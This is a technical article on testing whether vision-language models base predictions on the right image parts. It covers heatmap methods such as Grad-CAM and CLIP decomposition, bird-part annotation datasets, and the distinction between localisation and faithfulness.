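# Testing whether vision-language models base their predictions on the right parts of an image

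## What a part-localisation test asks

A part-localisation test checks whether a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, bases its output on the right part of an image. The tester picks a visible feature, such as a beak, and obtains a map from the model showing which places in the image count as evidence for that feature. The tester then compares the map with a point, box or outline drawn by a person. Standard evaluations of these models count correct answers but do not show what in the image produced them.

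A model correctly labels a photograph of a male northern cardinal, a North American songbird that is red nearly all over, including its beak. The tester then asks for the evidence behind the concept "red beak". A concept is a short text that names a visible feature and is offered as a reason for a label. The result is a heatmap, a grid of numbers over the image, each giving the share of an output attributed to one place. In this heatmap, the high numbers are on the wing rather than the beak.

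If the heatmap for "red beak" misses the beak, the image alone doesn't show why. The model may have matched "red" to the largest red surface, with "beak" making no difference. The beak may have mattered, but the procedure that drew the heatmap marked the wrong region. Or "red beak" may have had no role in choosing the label. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of how the models arrive at an answer.

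### From image to label

A CLIP-type classifier takes its name from CLIP, which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models* (2021). It has two encoders, networks that turn their input into a vector (a list of numbers). One encodes the image, the other encodes each candidate text, for instance "a photo of a northern cardinal". The classifier then computes the cosine similarity between the image vector v and each text vector t,

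$$\cos(v,t)=\frac{v\cdot t}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The text with the highest similarity becomes the label. Training on 400 million image-text pairs pulled the vectors of matching pairs together and pushed mismatched ones apart, so the classifier needs no examples of a new class, only its name.

This procedure computes one similarity per label, between the whole image and the whole text, and has no separate step for the beak. Li, Ma and Peng (2024) found in *DEAL* that CLIP's heatmaps for visually distinct concepts could cover the same region, or the background. They attribute this common fault to training that rewards a match with the entire description and does little to separate the concepts inside it. The cardinal's wing is an invented example of the same fault.

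A CLIP-type classifier can also reach its label through concepts. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, had the language model GPT-3 list useful visual features for each class, then scored the class by the average similarity between the image and those features:

$$s(c,x)=\frac{1}{|D(c)|}\sum_{d\in D(c)}\phi(d,x)$$

Here x is the image, c is a class, D(c) is the set of concepts listed for that class, |D(c)| is the number of concepts in the set, and φ(d,x) is the CLIP similarity between the image and concept d. The model predicts the class with the highest s. Dividing by |D(c)| allows classes to have lists of different lengths. Across several versions of CLIP, this method raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points on ImageNet, a benchmark of 1,000 object categories, and by about 0.4 to 2 points on bird species.

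Menon and Vondrick call the classifier explainable by construction, since anyone can read off which concepts scored high. That describes the arithmetic correctly but seems weaker as an explanation of why the classifier chose a label. In an example they put online, the five concepts for "cannoli" score 27.6 (for "chocolate chips"), 25.4, 25.0, 25.0 and 24.7, which average to 25.54, while "ceviche" averages 28.17. Each cannoli concept carries a fifth of the weight, so a single one would have to rise by about 13 points to close the gap. All the concept scores in the example lie within about 7 points of each other, so no single feature decided between the two dishes.

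The concept texts also contain the class name, as in "northern cardinal, which has a red beak". The class name is included because descriptions depend on the animal (a mouse's "long tail" is shorter than an elephant's "short tail"), but the word "cardinal" could then produce much of the score for "red beak". φ also still measures similarity to the whole image, so a high value doesn't show which part of the image matched the text.

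A concept bottleneck model predicts a label only from concept scores. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as f(g(x)), where g maps the image x to a list of concept scores and f maps those scores to the label. Their bird version uses 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, to classify 200 species. A user can overwrite one concept score and see whether the label changes, which shows whether that score mattered but not what in the image g responded to. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied explanation methods to trained concept bottleneck models and concluded that their concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

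A multimodal language model takes an image and text and answers in text. It needs no list of candidate labels, and a user can ask it for its reasons. But the reply is also generated text and might not describe the computation that led to the label. Training a model to state locations better doesn't necessarily change its internal evidence. On *VIGOR* (2026), a benchmark that draws heatmaps from a model's attention, such training raised the share of heatmaps peaking on the right region by at most 0.4 percentage points.

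### Patches, attention and heatmaps

Many of these models process images with a vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It cuts the image into small squares called patches and turns each into a vector. An image of H by W pixels with patches P pixels wide gives N = HW/P² patches. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 196 patches (a 14 by 14 grid) if they are 16 pixels wide but only 49 if they are 32 pixels wide, and a bird's beak may fill less than one of these larger patches.

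Attention moves information between patches. In every layer, each patch's vector takes in a weighted mix of information from all the others, with weights that the model computes separately for each image. An extra vector, the class token, doesn't correspond to any part of the image. It attends to every patch, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, and the model derives the label from the token's final state, which summarises the image.

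The attention weights between the class token and the patches form a grid over the image that can be displayed as a heatmap, but a patch with a large weight can contribute little to the prediction. Li, Ma and Peng (2024) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that a weight only determines how much a patch passes on, while the prediction also depends on the content passed on. Other methods use gradients (how much the output would change with a small change in a weight) or break the final vector down into contributions from each patch.

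Whatever the method, a heatmap is computed for one particular output, so "northern cardinal" and "red beak" each have their own. A plain CLIP-type classifier that compares the image only with species names never uses the similarity to "red beak" when it picks the species. For such a classifier, the "red beak" heatmap shows what the model associates with the phrase, but not why it chose the label. A heatmap from any method also shows only a location, not which property of that location mattered. For example, a heatmap concentrated on the beak does not show whether the beak's colour or shape produced the match.

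### Label, localisation and faithfulness

Any of three conditions can fail while the other two hold: the label is correct, the highlighted region matches the part that the concept names (localisation), and the model's output depended on that region (faithfulness). An invented case illustrates each failure.

A model can use the right part of an image and still predict the wrong label. The photograph shows a female cardinal, mostly brown with a red beak. The heatmap for "red beak" lies on the beak, and covering the beak lowers the concept's score, so the model did use the beak. But it predicts "zebra finch", another bird with a red beak.

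In one reading of the opening photograph, *localisation fails*. The label is correct, but the heatmap for "red beak" lies on the wing. Covering the wing sharply lowers the score for "red beak", while covering the beak has no effect. The heatmap correctly shows that the model relies on the wing, so the error is in the model's concept of "red beak".

Faithfulness fails when the heatmap highlights a part that the model did not rely on. Suppose a model labels a picture of a cardinal correctly and the heatmap highlights the beak. Covering the beak changes neither the concept score nor the label, but removing the bird feeder behind the cardinal changes both. The heatmap highlighted the beak only because the procedure that drew it tends to highlight small, high-contrast details.

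The last case is a problem for part-localisation tests because the model passes without using the beak. A model that does use the beak can also fail because its heatmap is poor. A localisation score therefore always depends on both the model and the heatmap method, and separating their effects requires interventions such as covering a region of the image and running the model again.

### The four combinations

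If faithfulness is set aside for the moment, a label that is right or wrong and evidence that is right or wrong make four outcomes. Papers in this area abbreviate them with the label's letter first:

| | "Red beak" heatmap on the beak | "Red beak" heatmap elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Label "northern cardinal" | RR: right label, right evidence | RW: right label, wrong evidence |
| Label "zebra finch" | WR: wrong label, right evidence | WW: wrong label, wrong evidence |

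RR is a double-correct prediction. RW is hidden in an accuracy figure because it counts as a success. Li and colleagues give an example in which CLIP correctly reports a red traffic light, but the evidence lies on red balloons. Their example of WR comes from GPT-4V, an older multimodal language model, which wrongly answered that a truck's door was closed and supported this with plausible remarks about the door's outline and the side mirror.

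Mao, Teotia and colleagues (2023) defined the four outcomes in *Doubly Right Object Recognition*, where the "evidence" was a sentence. They asked GPT-3 for the distinguishing features of each category, then used Google image search to collect photographs showing a given category with a given feature. The model under test had to pick the best-matching texts from a large set of the form "This is a photo of [category] because there is [rationale]". The rationale counted as right if the annotated one was among the top five. On the ImageNet categories, CLIP models got both the category and the rationale right in about 1% of cases or fewer.

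The scoring behind that figure is probably stricter than it sounds, because each photograph had only one annotated rationale. A model could lose the point for ranking other true features of the object above that rationale.

To address this, Mao and colleagues added a "why prompt", which is a few trainable vectors rather than a written instruction, to the sequence of image patches and left the rest of the model unchanged. They trained these vectors so that an image would match the sentence with its correct rationale, and the share of doubly right answers rose on all six of their datasets. But a model can select "because there is a red beak" even if nothing in its computation locates the beak in the image, and its score would be the same either way.

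Later work applied the idea to image regions instead of sentences. Li and colleagues define a double-correct prediction as a correct one backed by correct rationales that rest on valid visual evidence, so the location of that evidence matters. *Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a separate paper with the same main title, sorts predictions into the four outcomes by whether at least half of the heatmap's total value falls on the object. Its outlines cover whole objects, so a heatmap on the cardinal's wing would pass. It also draws the heatmap for the true class, whichever class the model chose. A WR result in its data therefore means that the model could find the cardinal when given the word "cardinal" but still chose another label, and it doesn't show what led the model to the mistake.

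### Shortcuts

A model that predicts the right label from the wrong part of an image may fail on other images, because a cue can accompany the label in one set of images but not in the next. Wang and colleagues give the example of a watermark or background shared by every training image of a class, which a model can learn in place of the object. They also describe a model that correctly detects tumours in X-rays from the area around them; doctors who found this out would have little reason to trust it. In robots, relying on the wrong cue can lead to physical errors. *Toward Low-Latency Vision-Language Models with Doubly-Correct Predictions in Egocentric Visual Understanding* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a robot that closes its gripper on empty space because its model correctly predicted "pass the wrench" from the texture of the background.

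More test images of the same kind won't expose such a model. An earlier conference abstract, also called *Doubly Right Object Recognition*, points out that the right reasons and the spurious ones both predict the label in existing benchmarks, so accuracy can't show which a model relies on.

Koh and colleagues cut birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background, so that all robins, say, appeared against the sky. In the test images, they shuffled which species went with which background. A standard classifier got 62.7% of these images wrong, against 17.5% for one trained and tested on the original photographs. Some of that increase may come from the pasting itself, but a good part must come from the backgrounds, because concept bottleneck models got only 48% to 50% of the same pasted images wrong. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to the concepts,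 because many species share a feature such as a black wing, which therefore appears against many backgrounds during training. Even so, the concepts protected the bottleneck models only partly, since their error rates on the original photographs were just 20% to 24%.

An experiment like this one can only test for a shortcut that researchers already suspect. Koh and colleagues had to decide beforehand that the background was the likely shortcut, then rebuild the dataset to test for it. A part-localisation test works on ordinary photographs and can reveal a shortcut nobody had thought of, provided someone has marked the locations of parts such as the beak.

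## Choosing part annotations and deciding where the evidence should lie

Testers rarely have to mark parts themselves, because several public datasets already record where the parts of birds and other objects are. Some datasets give a keypoint for each part, which is a single pixel, while others give a mask, which is all the pixels the part covers. The tester then has to match each concept to a part, and some concepts, such as "small", don't belong to any.

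### The datasets

| Dataset | Annotations | Images | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 15 keypoints and 312 attributes per bird | 11,788, of 200 species | Whether the heatmap for an attribute peaks near the named part |
| CUB-Part | Masks for 10 parts | 299 from CUB | How much of a heatmap lies inside a small part such as the beak |
| PartCUB-70 | Masks for 11 parts | From the first 70 CUB species | The same, with a separate mask for the neck |
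| PartImageNet | Masks for 2 to 5 parts per kind of object | 24,095, of 158 classes | Coarse parts of animals, vehicles and bottles |
| PACO | Masks for 456 object-part pairs, with 55 attributes | About 77,000, of 75 classes | An attribute of one particular part, such as a red handle |

Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, took the photographs for CUB from Flickr. Five online workers clicked on each part in every image, and the median of their clicks became the keypoint. Workers also answered 28 questions about each bird, such as the colour of its belly. The possible answers make up 312 yes-or-no attributes, which can serve as ready-made concepts. Each answer has a certainty code, so a tester can drop the guesses or give them less weight. Ramachandram (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, weighted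 the answers 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in training, from least to most certain.

Caltech warns on CUB's official page that the test images may overlap with the images used to train networks on ImageNet or other Flickr photographs. This overlap is probably a bigger problem for measuring classification accuracy than localisation, since class labels and captions don't give the positions of parts.

Saha, Cheng and Maji (2022) introduced CUB-Part in *Improving Few-Shot Part Segmentation using Coarse Supervision*. They drew masks for the beak, head, torso and tail, and for the left and right eye, wing and leg, on 299 randomly chosen CUB images. They estimate that drawing part masks takes five to ten times as much effort as outlining the whole object, which helps explain why there are so few. If a heatmap peaks on the right part in half of the 299 images, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points.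 It would be about 11 points on the 75 images they set aside for testing, and below 1 point on all of CUB. CUB-Part also has only one or two images per species on average, which is too few to draw conclusions about cardinals in particular.

In *Rounded or Streamlined Head?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built two part-attribute sets for their classifier OA-CBM, one of them based on PartCUB-70. According to the paper's supplement, PartCUB-70's 11 masks cover nearly the same parts as CUB-Part, plus the neck. If every photograph of the first 70 species has masks, that gives about 4,100 photographs. These species aren't a random sample of the 200, so a result on them may not hold for the rest.

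*PartImageNet* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2021) provides 111,960 part masks for images from ImageNet. Its parts are defined for broad categories, so all 14 bird classes are labelled with a head, body, wing, foot and tail, but no beak. A test of "red beak" can therefore only check whether the heatmap lies on the head, and a heatmap on a cardinal's red crest would pass. The annotators also discarded images in which another object or a bad viewpoint hid the parts, and images with more than one suitable object. This removes doubt about which wing belongs to which bird, but makes the test easier than it would be on ordinary photographs. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has since provided part annotations for 100 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

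*PACO* (Ramanathan, Kalia and colleagues, 2023) covers everyday objects such as chairs and kettles, and records attributes for individual parts as well as for whole objects, so the annotation for "red handle" includes the handle's mask. The 55 attributes are colours, patterns, materials and levels of shininess. None describe shape, which rules out a concept like "curved handle". Coverage is also uneven, with more than 6,500 masks for book covers and fewer than five for kettle cables.

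PACO gives some idea of how closely people agree on where a part ends. Ramanathan and colleagues compared its masks with experts' masks using intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two regions divided by the area they cover together. The average IoU was at least 0.75 for 90% of object classes. A heatmap with an IoU of 0.75 against a mask may therefore match it about as well as a second annotator's mask would. For PartImageNet, He and colleagues could not write rules that fixed the border between head and body in every pose, so they had the same group of annotators label all images of a category to keep the borders at least consistent.

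If no dataset marks the parts that a test needs, the tester can annotate a sample. In *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) labeled parts such as "beak" and "chest" in 15% of the CUB images. Other tests use machine-assisted masks, as VIGOR does, or regions that radiologists drew on X-rays.

### What a keypoint leaves out

The README file for *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* defines a keypoint as the centre of the part. The keypoint doesn't record how far the part extends. A heatmap peak 20 pixels from the beak's keypoint could be on a pelican's beak but well off a sparrow's.

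Wah and colleagues partly allowed for this by dividing the distance between a predicted and an annotated position by the standard deviation of the workers' clicks for that part. On this scale, an average worker would be off by 1, and the researchers' part detector was off by 2.47 on average. Workers presumably scatter their clicks more widely on a large part, so the measure allows larger errors there, but it still doesn't show where the part ends.

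Another workaround is to turn the points into regions. *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2017) assigns every pixel in the box around a bird to its nearest keypoint and treats everything outside the box as a sixteenth region, "context". *PARTICLE* (2023) applies the same rule only to pixels on the bird itself. In both cases, the border between two regions runs halfway between their keypoints, regardless of where the anatomical border is. Suppose a beak is 100 pixels long, with its keypoint in the middle, and the throat's keypoint is 20 pixels behind the base of the beak. The border then falls 35 pixels behind the beak's keypoint, so the 15 pixels of beak nearest the base count as throat.

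Qi and colleagues needed these regions to check whether features they had extracted from a bird classifier each corresponded to one part. They drew a heatmap for each feature and calculated

$$H=-\sum_p s_p\ln s_p$$

where s_p is the share of the heatmap's total value in region p, averaged over images. H is 0 if everything falls in one region and ln k if it spreads evenly over k regions, so e^H is roughly the number of parts that a feature covers.

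The average came to e^1.96, about 7 of the 15 parts. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later paper by the same Oregon State University group, reports that reviewers criticised this measure more than any other, many of them because 7 parts seemed too many. The group partly blamed the annotations. Six of CUB's 15 keypoints are in the head, a very small area, so a smoothed heatmap easily drifts from one to the next.

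That defence is plausible. A heatmap spread evenly over only the six head regions would have H = ln 6 ≈ 1.79 and count as six parts, although anyone looking at it would say it marks the head. But a heatmap spread evenly over both wings, both legs, the back and the tail would get the same score, so the score doesn't show that the group's features were any good. Averaging over images adds another ambiguity, because a feature that lies exactly on the beak in half the images and on the tail in the rest counts as two parts, just like one that always covers both.

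The group also tried PASCAL-Parts, whose parts were too coarse, and Places365, a dataset of scenes in which a heatmap on a bed could match "bed", "blanket", "pillow" or "sheet". They concluded that the field needed masks arranged in a hierarchy, so that a tester could choose the right level. PartImageNet has a hierarchy, but it goes from "quadruped head" to "dog head" to the head of one breed, without dividing the head into smaller parts.

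A tester can train a model to produce the missing masks, but they may be poor. Saha and colleagues trained one on a few hundred part masks together with CUB's keypoints and whole-bird outlines, and its masks had an average IoU of 49% with human masks. Keypoints remain useful for coarse questions, such as whether a heatmap lies on the head or the tail, and they exist for every CUB image. A tester can also merge the head's keypoints into one region, but then can no longer tell a red beak from a red crown.

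### From a concept to a region

Most CUB attributes name a part, and Wah and colleagues linked each of the 28 questions to one. Ramachandram used a fixed table that assigns 293 of the attributes to 12 parts, from 40 for the tail to 14 for the eye, and leaves the 19 attributes for size and shape without a part. Ramachandram needed the table to control which part of the image each concept score could draw on, but a tester can use such a table as an answer key. Six examples show where it works and where it needs changes:

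- "Throat colour: white". Keep it, with the throat's keypoint as the target. CUB-Part and PartCUB-70 have no throat mask, so a test that needs masks should exclude this attribute. Using the head or neck instead would mean guessing which of them the annotators counted the throat as.
- "Belly pattern: striped". Keep it. The masks only offer a torso or body, which includes the back as well, so a heatmap that passes with a mask could still be on the wrong side of the bird.
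- "Striped", with no part named. Exclude it unless the annotations show that only one part of this bird has stripes. Stripes can be on the belly, back, wings or tail. If the tester accepts all of these, nearly any heatmap on the bird will pass.
- "Wing colour: black". Keep it, and accept either wing, since the text doesn't specify a side.
- "Eye colour: black". Exclude it if the model's patches are much larger than the eye.
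- "Size: small". Exclude it. A model could judge size from the bird's proportions or from a leaf next to it, and no part annotation could show that either was wrong.

The left-right problem comes up with eyes and legs too. *PEEB* (2024) merges each pair under one name, which reduces CUB's 15 parts to 12. Ramachandram also gets 12 parts, by averaging the two positions in each pair, but when a bird spreads both wings, the average can fall on its body. It is safer to keep both points and accept a hit on either, or to put both wings in a single mask, as PACO does for repeated parts. *SCOPS* (2019) notes a similar problem with scoring its method, which finds parts without part labels. The method often treats the left and right wings as one part, which is reasonable, but measuring error against separate keypoints makes the result look worse than it is.

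Whether an eye is too small depends on the patch size. Most CUB photographs are about 500 pixels wide and high. After the image is shrunk to 224 by 224, a patch 16 pixels wide covers about 36 by 36 pixels of the original. An eye 15 pixels across would fill about 14% of that patch. If the heatmap has one value per patch, then even a heatmap that marks only the correct patch puts about 86% of its value outside the eye. Ramachandram's model divides the image into 32 by 32 patches, each about 16 original pixels wide, so the same eye is nearly as wide as a patch.

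Datasets handle tiny parts differently. He et al. asked annotators to mark every visible part, however small. *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (2022) left out PartImageNet's cars, partly because the side mirrors were too small to be useful. Leaving out small parts makes the scores more reliable, but it also removes the cases in which a model is most likely to base its prediction on something else.

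Some CUB attributes fit the table badly. "Primary colour: red" describes the whole bird, but Ramachandram treats only size and shape as whole-bird attributes, so the table has to assign a bird's main colour to a single part. A model that used all of the plumage would fail if its heatmap were scored against the table, so an outline of the whole bird is a better target. CUB's options for beak length compare the beak with the head, so a heatmap covering both should pass.

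### Hidden parts and invisible concepts

Even when an attribute is assigned to the correct part, that part may be hidden in a given photograph. If a branch covers the throat, no location is correct for "white throat", and the tester should leave that attribute out for that image. CUB's visibility flags make this easy. The excluded images can still serve as a separate check, because a model that gives "white throat" a high score while the throat is hidden must have inferred the feature from something else in the image.

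The part may also be visible but lack the feature. CUB has attribute percentages for each species and attribute labels for each image, and a test should use the labels for the image. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* gives an example with downy woodpeckers, whose males have a red patch on the head that females lack. One extracted feature fell on the red patch in males but on a different area in females. A tester who expected the red patch in every image would have wrongly counted the heatmaps for females as errors.

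Language models often write the concepts without seeing the photograph. *PEEB* prompts GPT-4 for a short visual description of all 12 parts of each species. For the cardinal, GPT-4 described the eyes as "small, black, and alert", but a mask can't mark alertness. It also described the throat as bright red "with sharp delineation from white belly", though it had just described the belly as light red to greyish-white. A heatmap for the throat description could reasonably cover the belly, and a test that accepts only the throat would fail it. Because every part gets a description, the legs have one even when grass hides them in the photograph.

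*Rounded or Streamlined Head?* has a plainer example, an animal whose claws are "retractable and usually hidden while walking". This description may be true and may help a reader identify the animal, but a photograph of the animal walking has no correct region for the concept. Before scoring any heatmaps, someone should check that the feature is visible in each image and that the text describes only the part assigned to it.

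### When the evidence isn't where the mask is

A wing mask covers the whole wing, but the detail that separates two species may take up only a small part of it. Wah and colleagues note that even expert birdwatchers can barely tell some sparrow species apart. Suppose two of these species differ only in a pale bar across the wing. A heatmap on the wing tip would pass a wing test while missing the bar. None of the five datasets has a mask for a detail like a wing bar, so a pass supports only the claim that the evidence was somewhere on the wing.

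For a species label, the evidence may also lie in a part that the tester didn't expect. Rathore and Tadepalli divided photographs into small segments and searched for minimal sets that were enough for a classifier. A set qualified if the classifier's score for the correct class stayed above 90% of its original value with everything else blurred, but fell below that when any segment was removed from the set. One photograph of a bird, a bee-eater, had at least three such sets. If the head alone is enough, and so are the wing and tail together, there is no single correct region for "bee-eater". However, a set that would have been enough isn't necessarily what the classifier relied on when it had the whole photograph.

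A beak mask is a fair target for the "red beak" heatmap because that concept refers to the beak. A mismatch between the mask and the "northern cardinal" heatmap is not necessarily an error.

Even a concept's score can draw on real evidence from another part. Ramachandram points out that attributes and species are strongly correlated in CUB, so a model can learn to score throat colour from a patch on the wing. If birds with a certain wing nearly always have white throats, the species prediction may be just as accurate as if the model had used the throat. In Ramachandram's experiments, training the model to look at the named parts barely changed its accuracy. The concept score is still misleading to a user who takes it as a report on the throat, and it will be wrong for a bird with that wing and a dark throat. A failed localisation test is good evidence that concept scores are misleading in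 this way, but it doesn't show that the species labels are unreliable.

The opposite can also happen, with the heatmap on the throat and the information coming from the wing. Attention mixes the patches' vectors, so the vector at the throat's position can contain information from anywhere on the bird. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) investigates this leakage between parts of the same object, using CUB's attributes and keypoints. To prevent it, the paper's model separates the parts at the input and processes each one without access to the others. An ordinary vision transformer doesn't separate them, so a heatmap can match the throat mask perfectly even if the colour information came from the wing.

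## Extracting a heatmap from the model

After choosing the target region, a tester needs a heatmap for one text, such as "red beak", and one photograph. A CLIP-type classifier returns one number for the pair, the similarity s between the image vector and the text vector. A heatmap method divides the credit for s among the image patches. Attention mixes the patches' vectors many times before the model computes s, so the credit can reasonably be divided in more than one way.

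### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed their method for convolutional networks, an older type of image model. A layer of such a network produces many feature maps, each a grid of numbers showing how strongly one learned feature responds at each place. Grad-CAM estimates how much each feature matters for the output, then adds up the maps:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\frac{\partial s}{\partial A_i^k},\qquad H_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k A_i^k\Big)$$

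A_i^k is the response of feature k at place i, and Z is the number of places. The derivative is how much s would change if that response rose slightly, and α_k is the average of this derivative over the image. ReLU turns negative totals into 0. Selvaraju and colleagues reasoned that places with negative totals probably belong to other categories, and their maps located objects less well without this step. The output s can be a class score, a word in a caption, the similarity to "red beak" or anything else that has a gradient.

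Each feature gets one weight for the whole image, so the weight doesn't show where the feature mattered. Suppose a model has a feature for redness with weight 0.5 and one for pointedness with weight 0.2. A wing patch with responses of 4 and 0 scores 2.0, while a beak patch with responses of 2 and 3 scores 1.6. The heatmap peaks on the wing, even if redness only raised s where something pointed was also present.

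In a vision transformer, the patch vectors can replace the feature maps. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) took these vectors from the final block of layers and arranged them in a grid. This doesn't work for CLIP, which builds the image vector from the class token alone. The patch vectors from the last layer therefore have no effect on s, so their gradients are zero. In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the next-to-last layer instead, but the heatmaps still had high values in places unrelated to the text.

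### Attention times gradient

Attention weights come from comparing two vectors. In each attention layer, the class token has a query q, and each patch i has a key k_i and a value v_i. The layer computes

$$a_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_j\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)},\qquad o=\sum_i a_i v_i$$

where d is the length of the vectors. The weight a_i depends only on how well the query matches the keys. The class token receives o, in which the weights multiply the values.

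A heatmap of the raw weights therefore leaves out the values. It is also the same for every text, whether "red beak" or "black wing", because CLIP's image encoder never receives the text.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, make the heatmap depend on the text by multiplying each weight by its gradient. A layer has several attention heads, which run side by side with their own queries, keys and values. For M heads, the method computes

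$$\bar A=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{h=1}^{M}\Big(\frac{\partial s}{\partial A_h}\odot A_h\Big)^{+}$$

where A_h is the matrix of head h's attention weights between all positions, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and + sets negative products to 0. A head whose weights barely affect s adds little to this average. To follow information through the network, the method starts with R as the identity matrix, in which each position is credited only to itself, and updates it at every layer:

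$$R\leftarrow R+\bar A R$$

The class token's row in the final R is the heatmap.

Li and colleagues seem to go too far in objecting that even gradient-weighted attention maps ignore the values. If g is the gradient of s with respect to o, then ∂s/∂a_i = g·v_i, so the product for patch i is a_i(g·v_i), which depends on the value v_i. However, the method leaves out negative evidence and the layers between the attention layers. If a patch adds 3 to the score through one of two heads and subtracts 3 through the other, its net contribution is 0, but the method sets the −3 to 0 and averages the two heads to get 1.5.

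### Grad-ECLIP

Grad-ECLIP uses a similar product, but only in the last layer:

$$H_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lambda_i\sum_c w_c v_{ic}\Big),\qquad w_c=\frac{\partial s}{\partial o_c}$$

The index c runs over the entries of the vectors, so the sum is g·v_i again. If λ_i were the attention weight a_i, the formula would match Chefer and colleagues' product for a layer with one head. But Zhao and colleagues found that CLIP's attention weights concentrate on very few patches, so they used the query-key products instead, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For three patches with products of 0, 2 and 4 (after division by √d), the attention weights would be about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87, while the rescaled values are 0, 0.5 and 1.

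The resulting heatmaps cover more of the object but are further from what the model computed, because a patch that passed on almost nothing can get a sizeable λ_i. Zhao and colleagues also drew the heatmaps by running the layer with a single head instead of CLIP's several, because separate heads highlighted more of the surroundings. But CLIP may have used those surroundings. Grad-ECLIP still did better overall than the methods they compared it with in tests that add or remove the highlighted pixels.

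They also compared the methods on ImageNet-S, a set of 12,419 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, using the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. Pointing accuracy is the share of heatmaps whose highest value falls on the object. Mass accuracy is the share of a heatmap's total value that falls on the object. Average precision (AP) measures how well a heatmap ranks the object's pixels above the rest.

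| Method | Pointing accuracy | Mass accuracy | AP | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 12.2% | 13.2% | 28.8% | 0.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 18.5% | 31.5% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| Chefer and colleagues | 47.1% | 44.4% | 40.7% | 8.9% |
| CLIPSurgery | 57.6% | 39.8% | 46.1% | 34.7% |
| Grad-ECLIP | 89.0% | 60.0% | 56.6% | 28.7% |

CLIPSurgery, which compares each patch's own features with the text, has the best IoU because it tends to give the whole object high values. Grad-CAM has a higher IoU than Chefer and colleagues' method, but its peak falls on the object less than half as often. Removing λ_i raises Grad-ECLIP's IoU to 33.1% and lowers its mass accuracy to 44.1%. The best method depends on the score, and the pointing column matters more for a tester who wants to know whether the peak is on the beak.

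### One contribution per patch

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split the image vector itself instead of using gradients. Every layer of a vision transformer adds its output to a running total, and the output of an attention layer is a sum over patches. The part of the image vector that comes directly from patch i is

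$$c_i=P\sum_{l}\sum_{h}a_i^{l,h}\,v_i^{l,h}$$

where l runs over layers, h runs over heads, and P is the final step that maps the total into the space shared with the texts. Here v_i^{l,h} is the value as the head adds it to the total. The heatmap's number for patch i is the dot product of c_i with the text vector. These numbers add up to the attention layers' direct contribution to the match, so the method includes the values and can show negative evidence as well.

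The heatmap leaves out the direct contributions of the model's MLP layers, which process each position separately. To check how much this matters, Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over many images. Replacing all the MLPs' direct contributions lowered the ViT-L/14 model's accuracy on ImageNet only from 75.25% to 74.12%. They could also replace the direct contributions of all but the last four attention layers without much loss of accuracy.

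Those figures cover only direct contributions. The early layers also shape the vectors that the last layers take as input, but the decomposition doesn't trace this effect, so it can't reveal information leaking from one part of the image to another.

Li and colleagues thought that adding up all layers equally let noise from the early ones obscure the heatmap. They weighted each layer by Δ_l, the fall in ImageNet accuracy when mean-ablation replaces it:

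$$e_i=\sum_l w_l\,P\sum_h a_i^{l,h}\,v_i^{l,h},\qquad w_l=\frac{\Delta_l}{\sum_j\Delta_j}$$

If ablating three layers lowered accuracy by 1, 4 and 15 percentage points, their weights would be 0.05, 0.2 and 0.75. With this weighting, the patch scores no longer add up to the match that the model computed. Because the weights are based on accuracy at recognising ImageNet's categories, a layer that matters for the colour of a beak but not for telling a bird from a bus could get a weight close to zero.

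In 2024, Li and colleagues compared heatmaps from CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet-Seg, a set of 4,276 photographs with outlined objects. They turned each heatmap into a region and calculated the mean IoU (mIoU):

| Method | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44.50 |
| Chefer | 47.47 |
| TextSpan | 54.50 |
| Weighted decomposition | 58.04 |

The score labelled "TextSpan" is for the unweighted patch decomposition, although TextSpan is the name of a different algorithm in Gandelsman and colleagues' paper. The "Chefer" score comes from an earlier version of the method, which multiplied the gradient by a relevance score passed back through the network instead of by the attention weight. All these scores are now outdated, and they are not comparable with the ImageNet-S scores, which came from a different CLIP model and different photographs.

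### Overlap with the object

Li and colleagues took their higher segmentation score as evidence of faithfulness, which only follows if the model used the object to make its prediction. Suppose a model recognises a cardinal from the bird feeder next to it. A heatmap that correctly marks the feeder would score lower than one that outlines the bird. A method that always outlined the most prominent object would score very well without using the model at all. Zhao and colleagues are more careful, and warn that good localisation doesn't necessarily mean good faithfulness.

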